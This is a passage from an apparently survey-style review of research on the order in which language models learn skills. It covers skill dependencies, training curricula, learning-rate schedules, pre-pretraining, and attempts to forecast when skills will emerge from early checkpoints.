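The count of 54 out of 76 cannot distinguish strict prerequisites from multiplied errors, since both predict that components come first. Neither predicts the 22 exceptions. A product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them, so a composite should not overtake its components except by chance. The exceptions suggest that some of the dates are noisy, or that the models were not using the components the researchers measured.

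### Practice on one skill can speed up another

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define the relation between skills by its effect on training. They draw an edge from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more examples in total to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone. A model has learned B when it reaches a set loss on new examples. This condition is demanding because, if B alone takes 1,000 examples, the mixture has to succeed with 500 examples of B and 500 of A.

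One test uses puzzles such as "b = not y, r = 1, m = b, q = m, y = not r", followed by a question about b. The model has to work from r to y to b, so b is the third link in the chain. A model with 125 million parameters learned to answer third-link questions in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained on an equal mixture of first-, second- and third-link questions than when it trained on third-link questions alone. Only a third of the mixture was third-link questions, so the model needed about a fifth as many of them.

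This is better evidence of a benefit than the order in which skills appear across checkpoints, because the researchers changed the data and measured the result. But the edges do not always run from simple to complex. In three-digit addition, practice on the tens digit helped a model learn the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, although the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. The tens digit often depends on a carry from the ones column, so questions about it may also give practice on the ones. Edges can also run in both directions, in which case neither skill has to come first.

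Training on related tasks also helped with real instruction data. One model was trained only on writing questions in Spanish, and another on equal parts of that task and three related ones. The second model's final loss on the Spanish task was 4.1% lower, even though it had seen only a quarter as many examples of that task.

The number of edges depends heavily on how skills are defined. When Chen, Roberts and colleagues divided one instruction data set by type of instruction, they found 97.4% of the possible edges, so nearly every skill helped with nearly every other. They found only 3.9% when they divided a collection of legal texts by source, and 42.7% when they divided a third data set by task category. Their experiments started from models that had already been pretrained, so the results do not directly show how much skills help one another in ordinary pretraining.

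### Why a learned step leads to the next

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, explain how learning one part of a task can make the next part learnable. Their inputs are random, each +1 or −1, and a network has to learn a function such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Each term multiplies the previous one by one new input. The last term alone is the parity of three inputs.

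In the networks for which they prove their result, each unit squares a weighted sum. A unit that receives two features u and v, both +1 or −1, with weights a and b, computes

(au + bv)² = a² + b² + 2ab × uv

It can therefore supply the product uv, while an adjustable constant cancels a² + b². With squared error, gradient descent changes a at the rate

2b × average of (remaining error × uv)

and changes b at the same rate with a in place of b. The unit gets a push only if uv is correlated with what the network still gets wrong. For the three-term function, training can then go as follows:

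1. The network learns x₁, which is correlated with the answer. The remaining error is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.
2. A unit that receives x₁ and x₂ can supply x₁x₂. The average of x₁x₂ times the remaining error is 1, so its weights grow.
3. The network now has x₁x₂ as a feature. A unit that combines it with x₃ can supply x₁x₂x₃, which is all that remains.

If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the second step fails. The average of x₁x₂ × x₁x₂x₃ is the average of x₃, which is zero, so nothing pushes the network to build the feature it needs.

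Abbe and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in a more standard network with 30 inputs. It learned a ten-term staircase almost perfectly, shortest terms first, but made no progress on the product of ten inputs alone. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30, and a partly correct choice has no correlation with the answer. With the staircase, a learner that tried one new input at a time would need at most 30 + 29 + ... + 21 = 255 trials.

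Networks can sometimes learn a function even when a step is missing. They can learn the parity of a few inputs without a staircase, for example, but the difficulty rises quickly as the parity involves more inputs. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn such functions when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the total number of inputs. The condition is that the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ fails because its second term adds two, so a two-layer network cannot learn it with that amount of data.

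The staircase also requires answers that reveal the intermediate terms. Ordinary text plausibly reveals intermediate steps in a similar way, since it contains many simple uses of a skill alongside complex ones. But nobody has shown that translation or arithmetic has this mathematical structure.

Some skills may depend on having enough pieces of knowledge rather than on any particular one. Percolation theory studies when scattered links join into a large connected network. If a learner sees random pairings of 100 objects with 400 properties, the links at first form small, separate groups. At around √(100 × 400) = 200 pairings, out of 40,000 possible, a large connected group starts to form. A skill that relies on such connections could then appear suddenly, even though the learner gained pairings at a steady rate. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this idea to transformers trained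 on a formal language.

### What happens when researchers block a component

A network's architecture can make one part depend on another, as when an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Otherwise, a model may learn a composite skill without first learning its components. In Minniti and colleagues' experiment, networks learned most composite tasks before their components when the composites were five times as common.

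*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested directly in BERT whether a component skill is necessary for the skills built from it. During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on words grammatically linked to the current one, such as the object of a verb, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. In all three runs, it appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and scores on the BLiMP grammar test began to climb soon afterwards. The jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so they were not caused by pass-or-fail scoring.

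The close timing alone would be weak evidence, because separate tasks can also follow one another closely when they compete for influence over the same weight updates. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues describe this as a "domino effect", in which networks started to learn some parity tasks just as they finished others.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended strongly to grammatically linked words. In other runs, they rewarded this attention instead, or applied the penalty only at the start. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

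| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The model's grammar never improved suddenly when the penalty was applied throughout training. The researchers conclude that the model needs the structure to handle complex grammar. But the model still scored 67%, well above chance, so it learned a fair amount of grammar without the structure. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words in general, which could explain some of the drop in its grammar score. Encouraging the structure did not raise the score, so the model may need only a certain amount of it.

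Brief suppression seems to have helped because syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy. With the penalty on, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in normal training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that the model was learning associations between words across the whole passage, with less regard for how close together they were. A short period of suppression let these associations develop earlier, and the syntactic structure then appeared sooner and more strongly. However, the improvement in loss was small and was no longer significant after longer training.

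When the researchers removed the penalty well after step 6,000, the syntactic structure never made its usual jump. The models were worst when they removed it while the other strategy was developing.

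## Does changing the order of the training data change the order of learning?

Changing the order of the training data probably doesn't change the order of the broad phases of training, but nobody has tested this properly for individual skills. Sorting the training text can make small language models train more stably and raise or lower their scores on particular points of grammar. However, most studies score only the finished model. Most also use a learning rate that falls during training, which weakens the effect of whatever text comes last.

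Reordering the training data is a useful test because it leaves the learner and the total data unchanged. If a model still acquires skills in the same order, that order comes from the learner or the data as a whole. If the order of learning changes, it depends on when the model sees each kind of text. Some changes are trivial, since a model can't learn French verbs before it has seen any French. The test is more informative for skills the model could practise at any point, such as plural endings.

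### How researchers sort text

A curriculum presents easy examples first, and an anti-curriculum presents hard ones first. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) compared both with a control called a random curriculum, in which the pool of examples grows over time but their order is random. This separates the effect of starting with easy examples from the effect of starting with few examples. Without any curriculum, their networks learned examples in a highly consistent order. Putting easy examples first helped when training time was short or the data were noisy, but putting hard ones first did not.

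Sorting text requires a score for difficulty. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, scored blocks of 2,048 tokens in three ways:

- Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the block.
- Word frequency is the average of log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3. A word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and one that occurs a thousand times scores 6.
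- Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A block with 25 verbs, 15 of them different, scores 3.

Other researchers sort by sentence length, by the text's loss under a unigram model, or by source, with speech to children before Wikipedia.

### Three curricula over 300 billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, in random order and in ascending order of each score. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model in random order and by verb variation.

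To compare how training progressed under the four orders, Elgaar and Amiri sorted the checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter models into five states based on statistics of the weights, as van der Wal and colleagues did for the PolyPythias runs. The models went through the same sequence of states under all four orders but spent different amounts of time in each. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that curricula change what a model sees within each phase and how long the phase lasts, but don't create new phases.

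This is evidence for an order that does not depend on exposure, but only a coarse one. The states describe the models' weights rather than their skills, so two models could pass through the same states while learning plurals and capitals in opposite orders. Fitting one set of states to all the runs also makes shared phases easier to find.

The curricula did make small models more stable. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale:

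noise scale = (total variance of the gradient across examples) / (squared length of the average gradient)

The gradient noise scale is roughly the batch size at which noise in the gradient is as large as the signal. In models with 14 to 70 million parameters, random order often gave a higher noise scale than sorted order, especially late in training. The loss of small models trained in random order also began to rise again towards the end. One possible reason is that sorting delays the text with the most variable gradients. The differences had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million parameters, so they may have more to do with the limited capacity of small models than with the order of learning in general.

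The effects on grammar were mixed. The table compares each curriculum's final BLiMP accuracy with that of random order, in percentage points. Superlative quantifiers are phrases such as "at most two". The other test covers clauses with a missing object, such as "what Patricia might take".

| Test and curriculum | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object, verb variation | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +8.8 |
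| Superlative quantifiers, word frequency | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 | −14.0 |
| Superlative quantifiers, verb variation | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 | −13.4 |
| Superlative quantifiers, age of acquisition | −35.6 | +12.0 | −9.9 | −7.7 | −3.9 | −9.0 |

The frequency curriculum started with text whose words are rare in everyday English, so the 14-point drop under it does not show that learning common words first is harmful. Much of that early text was code and structured data, partly because words missing from the frequency list could receive a score of zero. Ordinary web pages came late. The curriculum was still "easy first" in one sense, since models tend to have a lower loss on code.

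Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the frequency curriculum gave models too little early practice with quantifiers in natural sentences. Code also scores low on age of acquisition and verb variation, so the losses under the other two curricula fit this explanation. But the cause may then be the source of the text rather than the difficulty of its words. Sorting within each source would separate these two possible causes. The results are also noisy, and Elgaar and Amiri picked out these tests because they showed large differences.

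### Curricula with little data

Many curriculum experiments come from BabyLM, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were the most popular approach in 2025, but the best results came from new training objectives and architectures. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports much the same of the first competition, though one curriculum method brought a significant improvement. *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (Campos, 2021) found no compelling evidence that curricula based on linguistic difficulty improve pretraining.

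Some curricula help. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), one team limited training sequences to 32, then 64, then 128 tokens before using the full-length text. This raised the average language understanding score from 59.70 to 60.99.

In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) ordered training examples by a score based on how networks learn instead of on human ideas of difficulty. To compute it, they trained a model on examples in random order and measured how closely each example's gradient matched the average gradient. Sorting by this score improved accuracy by more than 10 points in some RoBERTa models and more than 4 in some Llama models. Neither ascending nor descending order was consistently better, so the gain probably did not come from moving from easy to hard. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, by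 contrast, reversing the verb-variation order removed the late accuracy advantage in the 31-million-parameter model.

A curriculum may also fail because the data barely differs from one stage to the next. In *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, Güven, Rogers and Van Der Goot (2025) found that speech to children of different ages differs little in syntax, so sorting it by age is a weak test of whether simple grammar should come first. Some of their curricula helped with reading tasks, but most of the improvement came from choosing cleaner data rather than ordering it.

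Stronger evidence that exposure matters comes from artificial languages. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained models on 96 languages that differed only in word order, with and without a curriculum that progressed from three-word to eight-word sentences. They then ranked the languages by how well the models predicted them. For LSTMs tested on short sentences, the results with and without the curriculum had a correlation of only 0.04, much lower than the correlation between runs with different starting weights. Which languages a model predicts best can therefore depend on the order of its training data. However, the experiment compared languages after training, so it does not show whether the curriculum changed the order in which a model learned the parts of one language.

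BabyLM models also train on too little text to test much of the usual order of learning. Charpentier and colleagues note that induction heads form only after billions of tokens, more than these models are trained on.

### Why a falling learning rate hides the effect of order

Suppose researchers move all the mathematical text to the end of training and compare the result with random order:

1. In the sorted run, the model sees mathematics only at the end.
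2. The learning rate is low by then, so each mathematical example changes the weights only a little.
3. In the random run, mathematics is spread throughout, so the model sees much of it while the learning rate is high.
4. The runs therefore differ both in when the model sees mathematics and in how much it can learn from each example.

Adding up the learning rate over all the steps shows how large this difference can be. If the rate falls to zero along a cosine curve, the last fraction f of training has this share of the total:

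f − sin(πf)/π

Ignoring the warm-up, the shares are:

| Part of training | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero | Cosine decay to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 10% | 19% | 19.8% |
| Last 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.16% |

With cosine decay, the first tenth of the text gets about 120 times as much total learning rate as the last. Later training can overwrite early changes, so the first tenth is not necessarily 120 times as influential. Still, a curriculum that seems useless may have a benefit that the small updates late in training cancel out.

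Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text than random order did. This advantage shrank as they lengthened the learning rate decay or lowered its final value.

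Constant rates have a cost, because decay also reduces the random noise in the weights. Luo and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints reduces this noise without shrinking the updates. Their average benchmark scores were:

| Learning rate | Random order | Ascending quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

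The sorted order helped most with a constant learning rate, but the differences are small, and the gain under cosine decay does not fit the simplest version of the explanation. The sorted run may also have reached a lower loss partly because it ended on text similar to the test data.

In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), changing only the learning rate schedule reversed which data order worked better. A 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. Mixing the mathematics with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it for the end when the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, but a higher loss when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from starting to lower the rate well after the mathematics was introduced.

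In two other experiments, data order also mattered more when the learning rate stayed high. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding more curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the rate had stayed high until then, but not with cosine decay. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) compared ten arrangements of the same data for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. The results varied about five times as much with a constant rate as with cosine decay.

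Valuable data sometimes helps most when it is placed before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured finished models' losses on each part of their training data. The loss was sometimes lowest on data seen well before the end, and adding high-quality data at that point gave the best results. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that when the learning rate decays linearly to zero, the loss is lowest on data seen slightly before the end.

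Elgaar and Amiri kept Pythia's original learning-rate settings for every data order. In their frequency curriculum, training therefore reached web text when the learning rate was low, which may have contributed to the poor scores on quantifiers.

### Brackets and logic before language

Researchers can make a more drastic change by training a model on an artificial language before it sees any ordinary text, which is called pre-pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tried several such languages in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. The best one required every bracket to close but allowed pairs to cross, as in "([{])}". A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that started with about 30 million tokens of this language needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that ordinary training reached after 1.63 billion, which is 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

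In a 160-million-parameter model, the benefit peaked and then declined as the bracket stage grew longer. Training on random strings made the model worse. Artificial text that copied only the brackets' unigram, bigram or trigram statistics worked less well than real bracket sequences, so the long-range structure seems to matter.

The model also reused what it had learned from brackets. Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model predicted text and judged grammar better with only these heads than with a random half. A model can therefore build some of the mechanisms for long-range structure before it learns English unigrams and bigrams, although it may go through similar stages within the bracket language.

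In a longer run, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model to predict the next step of a proof on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They tracked 17 of the small tasks from Liu, Sun and colleagues' study, including inflection, reading comprehension and composite skills. The model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model without the logic stage. The final scores were 87.4% with the logic stage and 77.3% without it.

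The saving of 36 billion tokens is uncertain because the ordinary model may have reached 80% only briefly. It finished below that level, so it must have fallen back after reaching it. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which favours pre-pretraining.

These studies mainly show a change in speed, and the order would stay the same if practice on logic sped up every skill equally. But the benefits were uneven. Scores on BLiMP reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens with or without pre-pretraining, while pre-pretraining improved inflection, reading comprehension and composite tasks much more. Uneven gains could change the order of skills learned at similar times, but Cheng and colleagues do not rank the tasks by when each model learned them. Hu and colleagues also found that some BLiMP subtasks got worse. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining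 Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* found no reliable gain in grammar from bracket practice in one configuration, so the effect on grammar may depend on the setup.

### A teacher's checkpoints as a curriculum

Researchers can also keep the same text but change the targets the model is trained to predict. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. In progressive distillation, the student learns from the teacher's early checkpoints first, then from later ones.

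*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* shows that training a student model on a teacher's intermediate checkpoints speeds up learning on sparse parity, where only a few of the input bits determine the answer. The correct answers give no hint about which bits matter, but a half-trained teacher's predictions can, much like the intermediate terms in Abbe and colleagues' staircase functions. The fully trained teacher's predictions do not provide these hints.

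In transformers trained on artificial grammars, Wikipedia and books, the teacher model gradually learned features that cover longer contexts. A student model that follows this order can learn faster, so the usual order may be helpful. But the intermediate stages are not always useful. In Edelman and colleagues' copying task, a simpler solution seemed to delay the final one.

### What would show that the order is intrinsic?

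Equal final scores don't show that two models learned in the same order. One could learn plurals first and the other capitals first, and both could still finish with 95% on each. If the learning rate is very low late in training, the results also don't show how much text placed at the end could matter. *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) found almost no difference between data orders when the learning rate was very small, though it tested this on small datasets outside language.

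Even if models learned n-grams in the same order after researchers reordered the training data, frequency could still be the cause, because "the" is more common than "the cat" in any ordering of the text.

The beginning of a sorted run would be a better test of whether data order changes learning order. Pythia learns inflection and copying within roughly the first 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of a 300-billion-token run. Under the verb-variation curriculum, that first 1% should consist mostly of text with few verbs, such as markup, lists and code. If the model learned grammar later than usual but still before common facts, the usual order would have held despite a large change in exposure. If it learned facts from the structured data first, exposure would have changed the order.

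A direct test would sort text within each source, use a constant learning rate with averaged weights, and check at closely spaced checkpoints when the model learns each of many skills. It would also need several runs with the data in random order. There would be good evidence that reordering the data changed the order of learning only if that order differed more between sorted and random runs than among the random runs.

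## Can early checkpoints predict what a model will learn late?

So far, early checkpoints have predicted later learning only in limited ways. Using the first 6% to 20% of a training run, researchers have estimated later benchmark scores with an average error of about 2 percentage points. One researcher has forecast when individual small models would start to copy from context. There is little evidence that anyone can predict from an early checkpoint when a large model will acquire a skill it does not yet show.

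A forecast can cover which skill a model will learn next, when it will learn a given skill, or how good it will finally be at that skill. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For example, someone may correctly expect a model to learn capital cities after plurals without knowing whether it will learn the capitals by 50 or 200 billion tokens.

### Rebuilding a learning curve from similar tasks

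In their study of 91 small tasks, Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks, such as translating a word and putting it in capitals. They did this separately for each model:

1. They gave the model prompts containing a few examples of a task and kept the prompts it answered correctly. They averaged its activations at the last token of these prompts to get a vector for the task.
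2. They measured the similarity of each pair of tasks as exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between the two vectors and s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. They set one composite task aside and used the similarities to give each of the other tasks a weight.
4. They predicted the missing task's accuracy at each checkpoint by adding up the other tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint, multiplied by their weights.

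The last two steps are a kernel ridge regression:

predicted accuracy at checkpoint t = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t)

K contains the similarities among the other tasks, k contains their similarities to the missing task, y(t) contains their accuracies at checkpoint t, and λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If just two tasks had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and accuracies of 50% and 20%, the prediction would be 38%.

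The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. But the method reconstructs accuracy rather than forecasting it, because predicting a task's accuracy at 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' accuracies at 500 billion tokens. Building the missing task's vector also requires correct answers from the model, so the vector can't come from a checkpoint at which the model always fails that task. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* doesn't state which checkpoint the vectors come from.

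R² also makes the predictions look better than they are, because here it is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves. A predicted curve half as high as the actual one could still score 1, and most curves rise during training, so they tend to correlate anyway. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to predict the composite ones, the average R² fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.69, but the average error rose from 11 to 24 percentage points. They also left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly those ending in a reversed word, so they did not test whether the method could predict that a model would never learn a task.

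The result suggests that when a model represents two tasks similarly, it improves on them at similar times. A real forecast would need vectors from an early checkpoint and learning curves from models that had already finished training.

### Predicting later scores

Loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy because it usually falls smoothly. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 finished training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model had 66% less error than a forecast that repeated the last known value, and the best curve-fitting method had 62% less. No method reliably picked out the runs that would later fail.

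Predicting a model's future loss would not be enough to predict its abilities. Earlier work found that performance on exam questions starts to improve once the loss falls below a certain level, but Berti and colleagues note that this link can fail when the test data differs from the training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 finished models by their loss on web text and found a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on hard reasoning tests. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho, which found that only a minority of formulas for predicting task scores extrapolate reliably.

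Their alternative is to show a checkpoint a written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example how often the right token is among its top five guesses. A model may follow a solution that it could not produce, so this measure can improve while accuracy is still at chance. They fitted its path through training with a power law,

f(t) = a − b × t^(−c)

and used the measure to predict accuracy. With checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of Olmo 3 7B, about 6% of training, they predicted its final accuracy on ten benchmarks:

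| Predictor | Average error (percentage points) | Benchmarks where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of written solutions | 2.4 | 5 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 3 |
| Amount of training | 5.5 | 2 |

The new measure was much better on average but not on every test. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from the amount of training was almost exact. These results all come from one training run that had already finished. On hard reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated their measure through pretraining but did not predict accuracy.

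Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network on the histories of other models. It receives a new model's accuracy during the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its predictions for the rest of training were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A standard formula based on average loss was off by 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

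These averages are weak evidence of whether a method can predict sudden changes. If most scores change by only a few points, a method can have a low average error and still miss the one task on which a model goes from failure to success.

Another approach is to detect a skill before ordinary tests can. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues proposed briefly finetuning smaller models on a task and using the results to predict when larger models would manage it without finetuning. Finetuning could reveal knowledge hidden by an unfamiliar answer format, but it may also teach the skill itself. The method predicts across model sizes, so it doesn't directly show when a skill will appear within one training run. Berti and colleagues also list PassUntil, which samples answers until one is right, so it can detect very low success rates.

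### Signs inside the model

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for an internal change that comes before a skill. The measure, called RankMe, estimates how many independent directions a model's activations use on a task:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Two directions with equal singular values give 2, and two that split the total 90% to 10% give 1.38.

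Billa trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, such as copying and multiplication. RankMe, a measure of the effective rank of a model's representations, fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. At all six model sizes, the low point came before the model learned the medium-difficulty versions of addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication.

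That is weak evidence of a useful warning, because the models learned these three tasks only after 2,600 steps or more. Anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps, such as the end of the learning-rate warm-up, would also come before the models learned them. RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones, but among the hard tasks it predicted the order no better than chance.

The same problem affects the result for Pythia-2.8B. Billa searched seven additional benchmarks for a skill that appears late and chose logical deduction, which involves working out an order from several clues. Accuracy was 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training, step 143,000. RankMe had reached its low point by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, which Billa describes as a warning of about 49,000 steps. But RankMe also reached its low point by step 256 on all seven standard benchmarks,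 so the drop doesn't indicate which skills will come late.

RankMe's collapse and recovery don't indicate whether a model will learn a skill at all, either. In Pythia-410M, RankMe on the logical deduction prompts also collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa left unlearned tasks out of the success rate, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

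Billa also trained linear probes to read the right answer from the activations, and they often succeeded before the model did. Part of this gap arises because the model was scored on whole answers and the probes on individual tokens. Just before the smallest model passed 50% on two-digit addition, it got 43% of answers right, while the probe got 75% of tokens right. The answers have two or three digits, so a probe with independent errors at that rate would get 42% to 56% of whole answers right. Copying is better evidence that the probes succeed earlier, because the same model got almost no five-digit strings right when the probe got 81% of tokens right.

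An early sign of a skill can also come from a different mechanism than the later skill does. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on several interleaved number sequences, each marked by a label. The model learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it could use the label to restart one, and it used separate circuits for the two tasks. In OLMo checkpoints, predictions of the second token of a translation also improved before predictions of the first. Partial success may therefore show that one part of a skill works without indicating when the other part will.

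### Forecasting copying in individual runs

Forecasting is easier when researchers know which part of a mechanism forms first. A previous-token head normally forms before an induction head, and Howe used this to forecast when 30 small transformers with identical settings would start copying. The warning sign was a previous-token score of 0.10. The models passed the copying test between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after reaching that score. The correlation between the times of the two events was 0.977.

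A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but typically gave only 50 steps of warning. It mostly detected the change as it happened, so a high correlation alone does not make a forecast useful. The runs were also fairly similar, so guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps, or about 15%. Howe's intervals, however, were only 300 steps wide.

Howe then fixed the rule before training new models. It predicted copying 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This held in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size made the delay about 2.3 times as long, which broke the rule. Howe replaced it with a proportional one:

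time of copying ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts copying at about step 5,950, and between 5,550 and 6,800. This held in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe had not used before. Howe had also correctly predicted the order found in the two OLMo generations before testing their checkpoints.

In this group of studies, only the forecasts for the new small models came before the training runs. The rest used finished runs, though some withheld the later data from the forecaster.

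The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the training data. Howe trained 33 models that could not learn to copy, because their text had no repetition or their design ruled it out. A previous-token head forms wherever it helps prediction, so the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy on a language that rewards knowing the previous token. It went off in none of the ten runs without repetition on the original language. A stricter alarm, which also required a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, gave no false alarms in either case, though ten runs without one are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The stricter alarm goes off only after the skill it is meant to predict has begun to appear, but it still typically gave 1,900 steps of warning.

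Howe tried a more general approach on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the underlying rule. One signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test, it also appeared in runs that never learned the rule, and it mostly detected changes Howe had made to the training. This failure matters because most late skills have no known equivalent of the previous-token head, so predicting them would require a general signal of this kind.

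PolyPythias includes repeat runs of the same configuration, contrary to Howe's argument that public checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one. A better objection, for copying, is that the checkpoints are too far apart. Pythia learns to copy between steps 512 and 1,000, and no public checkpoint lies between them. If a run started copying at step 800, Howe's proportional rule would raise the alarm at about step 670, inside the same gap. The spacing would matter much less for skills that appear tens of thousands of steps into training. Public suites also lack runs in which the skill being forecast cannot form, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

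### Why the date varies between runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the PolyPythias runs to measure how much chance affects when a skill appears. For each of four skills, they gave the models one prompt and found the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most likely. One prompt contained the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, so the right answer was 9. Another was a sentence to be completed with the right one of two names.

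Runs of the same size learned the same skill at very different times, and some small models never learned it. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned the counting prompt. The probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the sudden improvement.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before the jump. This restored most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do most of the remaining computation but was attending to the wrong tokens.

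They studied the cause in an artificial task where each output depends on some of the input bits. The model has to find the right positions, and the number of possible sets grows quickly, from 560 for 3 positions out of 16 to 4,960 for 3 out of 32 and 12,870 for 8 out of 16. The task was hardest to learn when the output depended on about half the positions, and longer inputs also made it harder. When the researchers pushed attention towards the correct positions, the long plateau disappeared.

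Before training, attention is spread over many positions, so the few useful ones have little influence on the output and training increases attention to them only slowly. A small initial advantage can then lead to much earlier learning, as in Zhang and colleagues' simplified attention layers. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that extra attention heads help because each one searches separately, which could also explain why larger models learn earlier. In the artificial task, runs with different starting weights learned the outputs at different times and in different orders.

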